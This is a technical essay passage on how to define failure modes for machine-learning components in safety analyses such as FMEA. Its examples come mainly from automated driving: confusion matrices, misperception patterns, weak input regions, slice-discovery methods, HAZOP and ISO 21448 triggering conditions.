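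Whether an error counts as a confusion of classes depends on the list of classes. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) derived classes from the behaviour that a legal text requires of a vehicle, then refined them by considering collision safety and perception. Their classes matched those in benchmark data sets only to a limited extent. A data set might, for example, put ambulances and delivery vans in one class, although other drivers must give way to an ambulance on an emergency call. An analyst who copied that data set's classes would have no failure mode for mistaking one for the other.

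### The car industry's list and a speed-limit reader

An analyst could start from the car industry's seven function failures instead of the detector's output. Campean and colleagues tried this on the cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. Its sign reader has two outputs, the new speed limit and the distance to where it begins. The distance is a continuous variable, and most of these failures apply to it as well as they apply to a valve. For example, an overestimated distance is an exceeding function.

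The speed limit is a categorical variable, because it must be one of a fixed set of values. Campean and colleagues find that two of the seven failures, degraded and exceeding function, do not apply to it, because either would be a wrong value, which they already class as partial function. They also add an eighth category, early function. Without it, one team might classify a correct but early output as unintended and another as intermittent, and a third might not think of it at all. Their scheme for categorical outputs therefore covers both the content of the output and its timing.

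| Output | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right limit | no failure | unintended or early function | no function or intermittent function |
| Wrong limit | partial function | unintended or early function | unintended function |
| No limit | no function | no function | no function |

A correct limit that arrives late can get either of two labels, depending on whether the car can make up for the delay. Campean and colleagues object to choosing the label based on the delay's consequences, since analysts should settle the failure mode before considering its effects. They want the specification to state both the target time and how to grade a delay.

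The scheme covers timing thoroughly but doesn't distinguish enough between kinds of wrong content. According to Campean and colleagues, drivers mainly complain that cars with these systems brake harshly after reading a limit that is too low, and speed after missing a sign. Reading 80 as 30 would cause the first problem, and reading 30 as 80 would have much the same effect as the second, yet both are "partial function" in the table. Speed limits have a natural order, so an analyst can restore the distinction by listing "limit too high" and "limit too low" separately. For categories without an order, such as "stop" and "yield", the analyst has to look at each pair.

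### An FMEA for classifiers

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published a method for examining such pairs. Czarnecki's slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, present it as the first of a family, with similar analyses to follow for object detection and for models that output numbers.

1. Arrange the classes in a hierarchy. In the slides' example, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" belong to a broader foreground class, and the foreground and the background ("other") together make up "any".
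2. List every combination of true class and output in a table, known as a confusion matrix.
3. Use the car's driving policy to work out what the car would do after each output.
4. Assess how far that departs from the right behaviour, both in added risk and in lost progress, such as a needless stop.

The broader classes let the model's output reflect uncertainty. If the model cannot distinguish between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", it can output the foreground class, which is less specific but still true. Czarnecki calls this under-classification, distinguishes it from misclassification, and considers it easier to analyse than a full set of probabilities. With three true classes and five possible outputs, the example has 15 combinations. Three are exactly right, five are under-classifications and seven are misclassifications.

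A hypothetical car illustrates how the assessment works. It stops for pedestrians and for anything in the undivided foreground class, overtakes cyclists, slows to walking pace when the output is "any", and ignores the background.

| What is there | Output | What the car does | Added risk | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | foreground | stops | none | none |
| Pedestrian | any | slows to walking pace | some | none |
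| Pedestrian | cyclist | moves out to overtake | high | none |
| Pedestrian | background | drives on | very high | none |
| Mannequin | pedestrian | stops | low | a needless stop |

The method is clearly better than a single line for "confusion of classes" because it traces each confusion to an effect. However, the grades depend on how the whole car behaves. If its designers decided that it should stop for cyclists too, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist would add no risk, even though the classifier had not changed. The analyst would have to repeat steps 3 and 4 after every change to the car's policy.

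Any mistake in the hierarchy also carries over into the matrix. In Czarnecki's example, a cow belongs to the background, so "background" counts as the right output for it, even though the imaginary car would then drive into the cow.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car's sensors had detected her and its software had interpreted her and the bicycle as an obstacle. But during the last five seconds, the classification changed rapidly and kept resetting. The system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

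A list of single-image errors describes this case poorly. The software did detect her. For a person pushing a bicycle, "pedestrian" is correct and "cyclist" is an understandable mistake, and many driving policies would have the car avoid both. An analyst who graded the outputs one at a time might find only a few moderately risky confusions.

Suppose a simplified driving system can work out which way an object is moving only after giving it the same class for one second, and starts again whenever the class changes. If the class changes every 0.8 seconds, the software can report an obstacle in every image for five seconds without ever predicting that a person will walk into the car's path. The failure mode is "keeps changing the class of one object", and detecting it requires comparing more than one image.

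The car in Tempe had a braking problem as well as a classification problem. Ladkin notes that Uber's system had replaced the automatic braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed. An FMEA of the whole car would need one line for the unstable classification and another for the failure to brake for an obstacle whose class was uncertain.

### Misperception patterns

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines errors over whole drives and calls a single wrong output a misperception. A frame misperception pattern is a kind of wrong output in one frame (one set of sensor data), such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres. A misperception pattern describes a sequence of frames, such as a drive in which at least 30 per cent of frames contain that error. The pattern is hazardous if it can cause a crash in a particular driving situation, so the analyst always states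 the pattern and the situation together.

Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A learned detector processes laser-scanner data ten times a second to detect vehicles. A separate tracker keeps a record of each vehicle and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. The researchers used physics and simulation to calculate that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle at least 14 times (nine plus five) before a crash becomes possible.

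The order of the misses also matters. Fourteen missed frames in a row can cause a crash, but two separate runs of nine are harmless because the tracker recovers between them. Counting missed frames would rank the second case as worse, with 18 misses against 14. For simplicity, Salay and colleagues treat any approach with 14 or more misses as hazardous, which overstates the danger.

An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more can be calculated with the same kind of sum Pai used for the sign detector. The researchers estimated the miss rate separately for crowded scenes and added a margin to each estimate to allow for the limited number of test frames.

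| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Rate with margin | Approaches with 14 or more misses, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 206 |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3 per cent of the total. Weighting the two rows gives an upper bound of about 1 hazardous approach in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of this bound. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in those scenes, but 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher rate. If the measured rates were exactly right, the same sum would give about 6 hazardous approaches in 10 million. Testing more crowded scenes may therefore be the most efficient way to lower the bound.

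Independence is the weak assumption, as it was for the sign detector. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector will probably miss in every later frame if it misses them once. If one stopped car in 1,000 were that unusual, the rate of hazardous approaches would be at least ten times the bound.

Still, the pattern is a much better failure mode than "misses a vehicle", because it excludes missed cars on the far side of the road and single misses that the tracker covers. But the number 14 depends on this car's tracker, brakes and top speed, so the analyst has to recalculate it for any other car.

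*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends the idea from missed detections to errors that vary in size. Braking slightly too gently may only move the stopping point by a metre, and even a large error may be harmless if the car can brake harder afterwards, so the paper describes a hazardous pattern by the size and timing of its errors. It also follows errors through the system, since a run of perception errors can cause errors in predicting other vehicles' movements, and then in planning the car's own.

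### Separate limits for accuracy, failure and safety

Many of the outputs discussed so far are inaccurate but harmless. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) explains how this can happen. It measures an output's error as its distance from a reference value, such as the true answer, and compares that error with three separate limits. The accuracy limit determines whether the output is accurate, the requirement whether it is a failure, and the safety threshold whether it can put the larger system into a dangerous state.

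Suppose a component estimates the distance from a car to the line on its right. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 10 centimetres of the truth, and meets the requirement if it is within 20. The lane is narrow, with a barrier just beyond the line, so an overestimate of more than 6 centimetres is dangerous. There is plenty of room on the left.

| Estimate compared with the truth | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
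|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm too far | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 cm too far | yes | yes | no |
| 15 cm too far | no | yes | no |
| 30 cm too far | no | no | no |
| 15 cm too near | no | yes | yes |
| 30 cm too near | no | no | yes |

In the fifth row, the output is inaccurate but harmless, because the car keeps a little further from the line. The last row describes a failure that poses no hazard, while in the second a hazard arises even though nothing has failed. Smith and colleagues call any way in which an output can contribute to a hazard a "hazard contribution mode". Only some of these are failure modes, so Smith and colleagues recommend using the category alongside FMEA rather than instead of it.

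One classification sorts outputs into four modes, according to whether the output is accurate and whether the developers expected such performance. For example, a detector that did well on average in testing might make an unexpected error by missing a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. Separating expected from unexpected errors helps developers choose remedies, because they can do a lot to prevent the errors they expect but must rely more on monitors and backups for the rest. The distinction depends on what the developers found in their tests, not on the output, so the same missed pedestrian could be expected or unexpected.

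### When an accurate output is dangerous

The best-known difficulty for this scheme involves a lane-keeping function that Smith and colleagues describe. Its learned component finds lane markings and estimates their distance, but the training data did not include temporary or removed markings. During roadworks, the component may correctly locate a removed marking and accurately estimate its distance, yet the car may then leave its lane.

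Suppose roadworks have moved the lane one metre to the left, but the old line on the right is still faintly visible. The component reports the distance to the old line with an error of only 2 centimetres. The car steers by that line and ends up a metre too far to the right, partly in the next lane.

As with the kangaroo, whether the model has failed depends on its function. If its job is to measure the distance to painted lines, its output is right, and the fault lies with whoever thought this was enough to keep a car in its lane. If its job is to find the edge of the lane now in force, the output is wrong by a metre. The second description seems better, because the car needs the component in order to stay in its lane. The 2 centimetres then describe how accurately the model measures the distance to the wrong lines.

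Smith and colleagues use "accurate" broadly, to include the best output by the measure used in training. Their other example is a drone trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The model learns that turning left is a good way to avoid a collision. When another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right. If the drone turns left while the other aircraft turns right, both move to the same side and may collide. Turning left was optimal for the reward the drone's developers had chosen, but it is still a failure by the standard of intended function because it did not serve the purpose of collision avoidance.

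Not every dangerous result is a failure of the model. If a detector correctly reports a stopped car 30 metres ahead and the brake controller reacts too late, the detector has fulfilled its function. A reasonable test is whether a component that fulfilled its function would have produced a different output. It would have for the removed marking and the drone, so the analyst should list those cases as failures of the model, but not the case of the stopped car.

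The estimate that was 8 centimetres too far is a less clear case. A better component would have given a more accurate estimate, but this one met its requirement, which was looser than the safety threshold. Avižienis and colleagues would trace the problem to the specification, so the analyst can list "overestimates the distance to the line by more than 6 centimetres" as the failure mode and the loose requirement as its cause.

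### One line for many causes

Output types are useful in practice mainly because analysts can list them before anyone has trained a model. They need to know only the form of the output and how the rest of the system uses it. A team can therefore decide early that missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting one who isn't there, and design the brakes and driving policy accordingly. The list also remains valid when developers retrain the model or replace it with one that has the same form of output.

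Because the list doesn't depend on the model, it is also a poor guide to prevention. A pedestrian missed at dusk and a pedestrian missed because a software update resized the images wrongly both fall under "misses a pedestrian". An engineer couldn't tell from that entry whether to collect images taken at dusk or check the update. To that extent, Salay and colleagues were right in 2017 that very different faults lead to the same failure.

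### Free text

The types of wrong output are easy to list for a detector, whose output has separate parts, but not for every component of a self-driving car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning have no ground truth. They would count a prediction as wrong if it excluded a turn that another car might plausibly make, and would judge a plan by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy. An analyst can still name some prediction and planning errors, but can't derive them by comparing each output with one correct answer.

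Errors in a language model's written answer are even harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "Can I return a mattress I have slept on?" The shop accepts such returns within 30 days if the customer has kept the packaging. The assistant replies, "Yes, you have 30 days."

One analyst might call this an omission, because the reply leaves out the condition about packaging. Another might call it a false statement, because the answer is "no" for a customer who has thrown the packaging away. A third might use the car industry's list and call it partial function. All three labels are defensible, and the form of the output doesn't favour any of them. If the reply had also promised free collection, which the shop doesn't offer, the analysts would have to decide whether to count the two errors as one failure or two.

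They could sort the answers by what happens to the customer, such as "pays to send back a mattress that the shop then refuses". That is often the most useful thing to know, but it is an effect, and an omission, an invented rule or a mistake about the date could all lead to it. Campean and colleagues' objection to grading delays by their consequences also applies here.

Developers can sometimes restrict the form of the output so that the possible errors are easier to list. The shop could have the model fill in three fields (whether the shop accepts the return, the number of days and any conditions) and have an ordinary program write the reply. The analyst could then list a wrong decision, a wrong number of days, and a missing or invented condition as the failure modes. Similarly, if a car's voice control model must choose from a fixed set of commands, it can fail by issuing no command, the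 wrong command, a command that nobody gave or a late command.

For open-ended text, the team has to write its own list of error types and check that people can use it consistently. If two analysts separately sorted the same 100 faulty answers and put 40 of them under different types, the count for each type would depend heavily on who did the sorting. Clearer definitions would help in some cases. For example, a rule could say that an answer counts as an omission when everything it states is true for some customers. Some faults would still appear only in a sequence of outputs, as with a detector, such as when the assistant gives a customer 30 days in one reply and 14 in the next.

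## Failure modes defined by regions of the input space

"Misses pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk" is a more helpful entry in an FMEA table than "misses a pedestrian", because it identifies the region of the input space where the detector does badly. Machine-learning researchers call such a region an error slice or a blindspot, and many treat it as a failure mode in its own right.

### The definition of a weak region

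Take a set of inputs *R*, such as all images of pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk. As in Pai's formula, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the input *x*, and *w*(*x*) is 1 if the model's output for it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The region's share of use and its error rate are

*P*(*R*) = Σ *p*(*x*) and *e*(*R*) = Σ *w*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *P*(*R*),

where both sums run over the inputs in *R*. The region is weak if it meets three conditions:

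- **Occurrence:** *P*(*R*) is at least a set minimum.
- **Margin:** *e*(*R*) exceeds the model's overall error rate by at least a set amount, ε.
- **Description:** people can tell from a short description whether an input belongs to *R*, without knowing the model's output.

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images that each show a pedestrian, and misses the pedestrian in 400 of them, or 4 per cent. The team sets the minimum share at 1 per cent and the margin at 10 percentage points, so a weak region needs at least 100 images and an error rate of at least 14 per cent.

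| Candidate region | Images | Misses | Error rate | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a grey coat carrying a ladder | 1 | 1 | 100% | occurrence |
| Daylight | 7,000 | 175 | 2.5% | margin |
| Everything the detector missed | 400 | 400 | 100% | description |
| Dusk | 1,500 | 175 | 11.7% | margin |
| Dark clothes at dusk | 500 | 150 | 30% | none |

Without the occurrence condition, every wrong output would be its own failure mode. The man with the ladder fits a clear description on which the model's error rate is 100 per cent, and so would most of the other misses if someone described them closely enough. The team would end up with a list of 400 failure modes, few of which would apply to the next drive.

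Without the margin, daylight would be a failure mode, although the detector does better in daylight than elsewhere. So would Tuesdays.

The description condition excludes the set of all 400 misses. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) that anyone can find a set with a high error rate by collecting the errors, but they learn nothing new from it. A developer could not use it to decide which images to add to the training data.

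The share has to come from actual use, because test sets often contain rare conditions in unrealistic proportions. Signs half covered by snow made up 12 per cent of images at one of the imaginary airports and 0.1 per cent at the other, so with a minimum share of 1 per cent they are a weak region only at the first. A team might reasonably lower the minimum where a miss could kill someone.

Researchers differ about what to compare a region with. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare it with the inputs outside it, whereas Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare it with all inputs, including its own. The two gaps are related by

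*e*(*R*) − overall rate = (1 − *P*(*R*)) · (*e*(*R*) − rate outside *R*).

The error rate outside a region is almost equal to the overall error rate when the region is small, but not when it is large. Suppose night images make up 40 per cent of the total, and a detector misses 12 per cent of pedestrians at night and 2 per cent by day. The overall miss rate is then 6 per cent. The night rate is 10 points above the day rate but only 6 points above the overall rate, so with a margin of 8 points, night counts as a weak region when compared with day but not when compared with the overall rate.

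A detector that missed 30 per cent of pedestrians in all conditions would have no weak regions. The margin therefore can't replace absolute limits, like the ones Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for day and night.

### Conditions listed before testing

Engineers can list candidate regions before they have any test results. One method comes from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which the process industries have used since the 1970s. Analysts list the parameters of each part of a plant, such as the flow in a pipe, and combine each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". They then ask what "no flow" or "reverse flow" would mean, what could cause it and what would follow.

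Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), applied this to computer vision by tracing the path from light source to algorithm. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes one or more objects and enters the camera's optics. The camera's electronics then turn it into data for the algorithm. Information can get lost at any of these points. The analysis covered seven parts of this process, which had 52 parameters in total, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. Working through the 884 combinations took about a year. The result was 947 entries, because some combinations had several meanings and others had none.

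The table gives four of the entries in simplified form. The last column applies them to the airport sign detector.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Hazard | Possible region for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | more | overexposed objects | signs in direct glare |
| Object, texture | no | a surface with nothing to match | signs faded to a single colour |
| Objects, positions | spatially periodic | confusion between similar objects | rows of identical signs |
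| Camera electronics, exposure | less | details lost in the dark | signs in deep shade |

Such a list helps find gaps in test data. Six experts went through the entries for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant, then looked for those hazards in three popular test sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, with only 76 of the 289.

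To check whether the hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The error rate in those areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, with an average of about 1.6. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), used nine algorithms and found that images containing hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

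This is decent evidence that experts can predict what makes an image hard, but weaker evidence about any particular learned model, which may perform well on images with glare and fail on something nobody listed. A checklist entry is only a candidate failure mode until someone has measured the model's error rate on images with that hazard. *WildDash*, a later set of driving images, makes this measurement easier by recording which hazards each test image contains and scoring an algorithm separately on each hazard.

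HAZOP also depends heavily on the people who do it, as *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns. Many weaknesses involve two conditions at once, such as dark clothes and dusk, and the 289 hazards for stereo vision form 41,616 pairs. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a measure that finds combinations missing from a test set, but notes that engineers must then filter out unlikely ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

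### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The car industry's nearest equivalent is the triggering condition. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, certain foreseeable misuse. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend. The system's limited accuracy is the functional insufficiency.

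Several conditions can build up until they trigger the reaction together. Misuse can also be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. ISO calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can set off such a reaction. Entries in the CV-HAZOP checklist have roughly this status.

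Triggering conditions and weak regions overlap but differ. A triggering condition has to contribute to danger, but its definition sets no minimum frequency or margin, so one strange sign on one bend could qualify. A weak region has to be common enough, and the model has to perform badly enough in it, but the errors may be harmless. If an animal detector often confuses deer with dogs in snow and the car brakes for both, snow is a weak region for the detector but does not trigger a hazard. An FMEA team that borrows its regions from an ISO 21448 analysis should therefore expect some to be too rare to show up in its error statistics.

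### Searching the listed conditions for weak ones

Gannamaneni and colleagues search test results along dimensions that safety experts choose in advance, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, assigns each pictured pedestrian a value on every dimension. A search algorithm then ranks combinations of values by error rate and by how many pedestrians they cover. Each result is already a description, such as "male, more than 90 per cent hidden".

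CLIP makes mistakes on small, dark or partly hidden figures, and those mistakes blur the results. Suppose that 60 per cent of the pedestrians it labels "dark clothes" really wear them, as do 5 per cent of those it labels otherwise. The detector misses 20 per cent of the first group and 6.25 per cent of the second. If *a* is the true miss rate for dark clothes and *b* the rate for other clothes, then

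0.60*a* + 0.40*b* = 20 and 0.05*a* + 0.95*b* = 6.25,

which gives *a* = 30 per cent and *b* = 5 per cent. Without the correction, the weakness would look a third smaller than it is.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on CLIP's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true, which makes sense because a figure too dark for one model is often too dark for the other. They derive extra terms to account for the dependence, but estimating those terms takes a lot of human labelling.

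### Grouping the errors first

A search like this can only find weaknesses along the chosen dimensions, and a developer might not think to list the relevant one. In an example from Eyuboglu and colleagues, models trained to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to rely on the drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment. X-rays that show a drain may not be marked in hospital records, in which case developers can't use the records to sort them.

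Slice discovery methods try to find such regions from the inputs, the correct labels and the model's outputs. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, has three steps.

1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, in which similar inputs have similar numbers. Many earlier methods used the tested model's own representation. Domino uses a separate network, such as CLIP, that represents images and text in the same space.
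2. **Slice.** An algorithm sorts the inputs into groups whose members have similar representations, the same correct label and the same output. One group might be X-rays that look alike, show a collapsed lung and got the answer "healthy".
3. **Describe.** The program averages the representations in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves what is special about the group. It then picks the phrase from a large collection that best matches the difference.

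The slicing step assumes that every input belongs to one of several hidden groups and adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible. An input with representation *z*, label *y* and output *ŷ* contributes, for each group *j*,

P(*j*) · P(*z* | *j*) · [P(*y* | *j*) · P(*ŷ* | *j*)]^γ.

γ sets how much weight errors get relative to appearance. When γ is zero, the algorithm groups inputs only by appearance. If γ is very large, the algorithm groups inputs by type of error regardless of what the images show, and the groups become hard to describe.

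On photographs, CLIP's representation did better than the tested classifier's by nearly 15 percentage points. The measure was the share of the ten inputs most strongly assigned to a group that belonged to the right region. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, like the chest drain. A classifier has to represent a clue in order to use it, but it may not represent what distinguishes a rare kind of input that it ignores.

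Newer methods change the order of the steps or involve people. *CASPER* (2026), which uses regions to prioritize tests after a change to a system built on a language model, describes one such method, called LADDER. LADDER maps the tested classifier's image representations into a space shared with text, subtracts the average for wrongly classified images from the average for correctly classified ones, and retrieves sentences that match the difference. For the X-rays, such a sentence might mention a chest drain. Images that lack the attributes in those sentences form the candidate region.

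*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to help propose hypotheses about where a detector might fail, including hypotheses about relations between objects. A second model, which handles images and text, collects the objects that match each hypothesis, and a statistical test checks whether the errors follow it. This seems better suited to FMEA because every region has a description before anyone looks at its error rate. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method that involves a person on classifying toxic text. The person confirms whether selected examples belong to a region, and the algorithm uses the answers to refine the region.

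### How often the methods find a planted region

Nobody knows all the weak regions of an ordinary model, so researchers plant some and check whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings with photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings, a subclass was rare in the training data. In others, a misleading clue was correlated with the right answer, and in others still, many of a subclass's labels were wrong. Their method, Domino, identified 36 per cent of the planted regions, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35 to 41 per cent of regions, depending on the type of region.

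Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, studied what causes these methods to miss weak regions. They generated simple drawings of squares, circles and other shapes and trained networks to report whether a drawing contained a square. They deliberately mislabelled the training drawings in one to three chosen regions of the input space. The networks were right about 99 per cent of the time outside those regions and almost never inside them, so the researchers knew every weak region.

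They counted a region as found if the groups that lay at least 80 per cent inside it together covered at least 80 per cent of it. They then repeated the experiment with photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50 per cent.

| Method | Regions found in drawings | Regions found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (their own) | 88% | 48% |

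Even with the easier criterion, the best method missed more than half of the planted regions in photographs. The models may also have had natural weaknesses that complicated the search, and regions planted with false labels may differ from those that arise by themselves.

Every method did worse when a model had more weak regions. A large share of the misses occurred because a method merged two regions into one group. For example, a method might put "elephants with people" and "zebras" into a single group of animals, and an engineer who looked at it would probably describe it wrongly. Most methods also had more trouble with specific regions, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as all zebras. In the drawings, all the methods were worse at finding regions that depended on the square's position.

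Two settings of one method did almost equally well on average but differed in whether they found broad or specific regions, so any single setting may miss some of a model's weaknesses. Developers of ordinary models don't have the right answers to tune the settings against.

In an FMEA, an empty result from slice discovery is therefore poor evidence that a model has no weak regions. A positive result is stronger evidence, but it still needs checking.

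### Overlapping regions and accidental ones

When regions overlap, one error can belong to several of them. Suppose a detector misses 60 pedestrians at night and 50 in rain, and both counts include the same 30 misses on rainy nights. If night and rain are separate lines in the FMEA, adding them gives 110 misses when there were 80. The analyst can avoid this by using three lines that don't overlap (dry nights, rainy days and rainy nights), or by keeping the two lines and not adding them up.

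The same errors can also be grouped in many ways. In the table of candidate regions, dusk did not qualify because its error rate was less than 10 points above the overall rate. With a margin of 5 points it would qualify, although the detector missed only 25 of the 1,000 pedestrians in lighter clothes at dusk. "People walking home from work in winter" might cover most of the same misses. The error counts support "dark clothes at dusk" over "dusk", but they can't rule out every other description. How finely to divide the failures depends partly on what the team will do with the result.

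Johnson and colleagues studied how people make this choice. They showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs from Domino and PlaneSpot, and other groups drawn at random from a detector's errors, and asked them to describe where the detector did badly. Different people often described the same group differently. For each of the 180 descriptions, they then collected up to 40 matching photographs and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Descriptions based on groups from Domino and PlaneSpot were more often correct than those based on random errors.

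But the researchers found no significant association between how coherent a group looked (how many of its photographs matched a person's description) and whether the description was correct (whether the model really did badly on such photographs). One reason may be how the methods select images. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is right on 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors returns only the other 10 per cent, so someone who looks at that group may conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

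Chance can also make regions look weak. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians under all conditions, so it has no weak regions. An engineer examines 1,000 describable regions with 100 test images each and calls a region weak if it contains at least ten misses. If the misses fall at random, each region has a 2.8 per cent chance of reaching ten, so the engineer can expect to call 28 regions weak. All of them will have sensible descriptions, because the engineer searched only describable regions. Testing each of the 28 on 100 new images would show that most were due to chance, since on average fewer than one would reach ten misses again.

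Testing a description on new images can't show that the property it describes causes the errors. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, illustrate this with made-up figures for a camera-based detector that misses 5.5 per cent of objects. In their example, weather affects both the brightness and the detector, so the detector misses fewer objects in bright images even though high brightness by itself makes detection slightly worse. An engineer might therefore add software that brightens every image, but this raises the miss rate to 5.66 per cent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness, as a causal analysis suggests, lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

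The differences are small, but the mistake is easy to make with any region. Whether it matters depends on the remedy. The correlation is enough if the operator uses the detector only when it is bright outside, because bright days do have fewer misses, but it isn't enough if the engineer wants to change the images or the training data.

### A circumstance or a way of failing

An engineer used to hardware may object that dusk is not a way of failing. A failure table for a valve lists "unable to open" as the failure mode and cold weather, if at all, as a cause. In HAZOP, engineers study deviations in a process's parameters and don't present them as failure modes. ISO also distinguishes the triggering condition from the "output insufficiency", its term for what results when a condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system. A region of the input space doesn't determine what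 goes wrong, since at dusk a detector can miss a pedestrian or mistake a post for one.

Those who treat regions as failure modes can reply that designers can act on regions. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that weak regions are useful because they match the dimensions safety experts care about, and actionable because developers can collect more data for them. Software testers already do something similar, according to Sahu and Carlan, when they use models of likely defects to separate the inputs that lead to incorrect behaviour from the rest, and then choose tests from those inputs. If a model can't be improved enough, its designers can restrict the conditions of use, which is one of the safety measures ISO lists.

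Some circumstances that affect a model's input are listed as failure modes in a neighbouring component's table. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) carried out an FMEA of a vehicle's camera and listed ice and rain on the lens as failures that alter the image. For the detector that receives the image, "ice on the lens" is an input region. As with the valve and its actuator, the column it belongs in depends on which component the engineer is analysing. This doesn't help with dusk, which involves no component failure.

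The objection seems right about the wording of the table, but it doesn't justify leaving regions out. The analyst can list the kind of wrong output as the failure mode and the region as a cause, or write both on one line when the region needs its own rating or remedy. "Misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk" describes a way of failing that an engineer can test for.

The best region for one purpose may be wrong for another. To retrain the detector, the developers need images of people in dark clothes at dusk. To exclude the condition instead, they would have to switch the function off for all 1,500 pedestrians at dusk to avoid the 500 difficult ones, because the car's light sensor can register dusk but not clothing.

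## Failure modes defined by causes inside the model

An entry such as "misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk" describes what went wrong and when, but not why. Some safety engineers therefore define the failure mode as a defect inside the trained model, such as a tendency to recognise people by bright clothing, and treat the missed pedestrian as its effect.

Defining failure modes by causes inside the model directs attention to what developers have to repair. It also connects errors that look unrelated but share a cause. A pedestrian detector that relies on bright clothing may miss a man in a black coat and also mistake an orange traffic cone for a pedestrian. Sorting failures by output separates these errors, although the same change to the training data might fix both.

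### From the training data to the wrong output

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out the chain behind this view:

1. The training data or the model's architecture has a limitation.
2. The limitation leaves an insufficiency in the trained model.
3. An input in use, the triggering condition, exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model gives an erroneous output.
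5. Later processing doesn't compensate for the error, and the system may do something unsafe.

Burton adapted the chain from Avižienis and colleagues, with the insufficiency in the place of their mistyped plus sign.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives an example that fits the chain. The developers of a road-sign detector had about 52,000 images from German roads, but too few showed heavy rain. A detector trained on those images alone might not have learned to recognise a stop sign through a wet, blurry lens, and the first downpour could have exposed this weakness. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the car would still have stopped unless the detector missed the sign in too many of them. The developers intervened at the first step by generating artificial images of rain.

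Burton describes an analysis similar to FMEA that starts from "the various types of insufficiencies (failure modes)". But in Burton's worked example, a pedestrian detector, the kind of error and the insufficiency have separate columns. Three of the rows are, in simplified form:

| Kind of error | Insufficiency | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated confidence scores |
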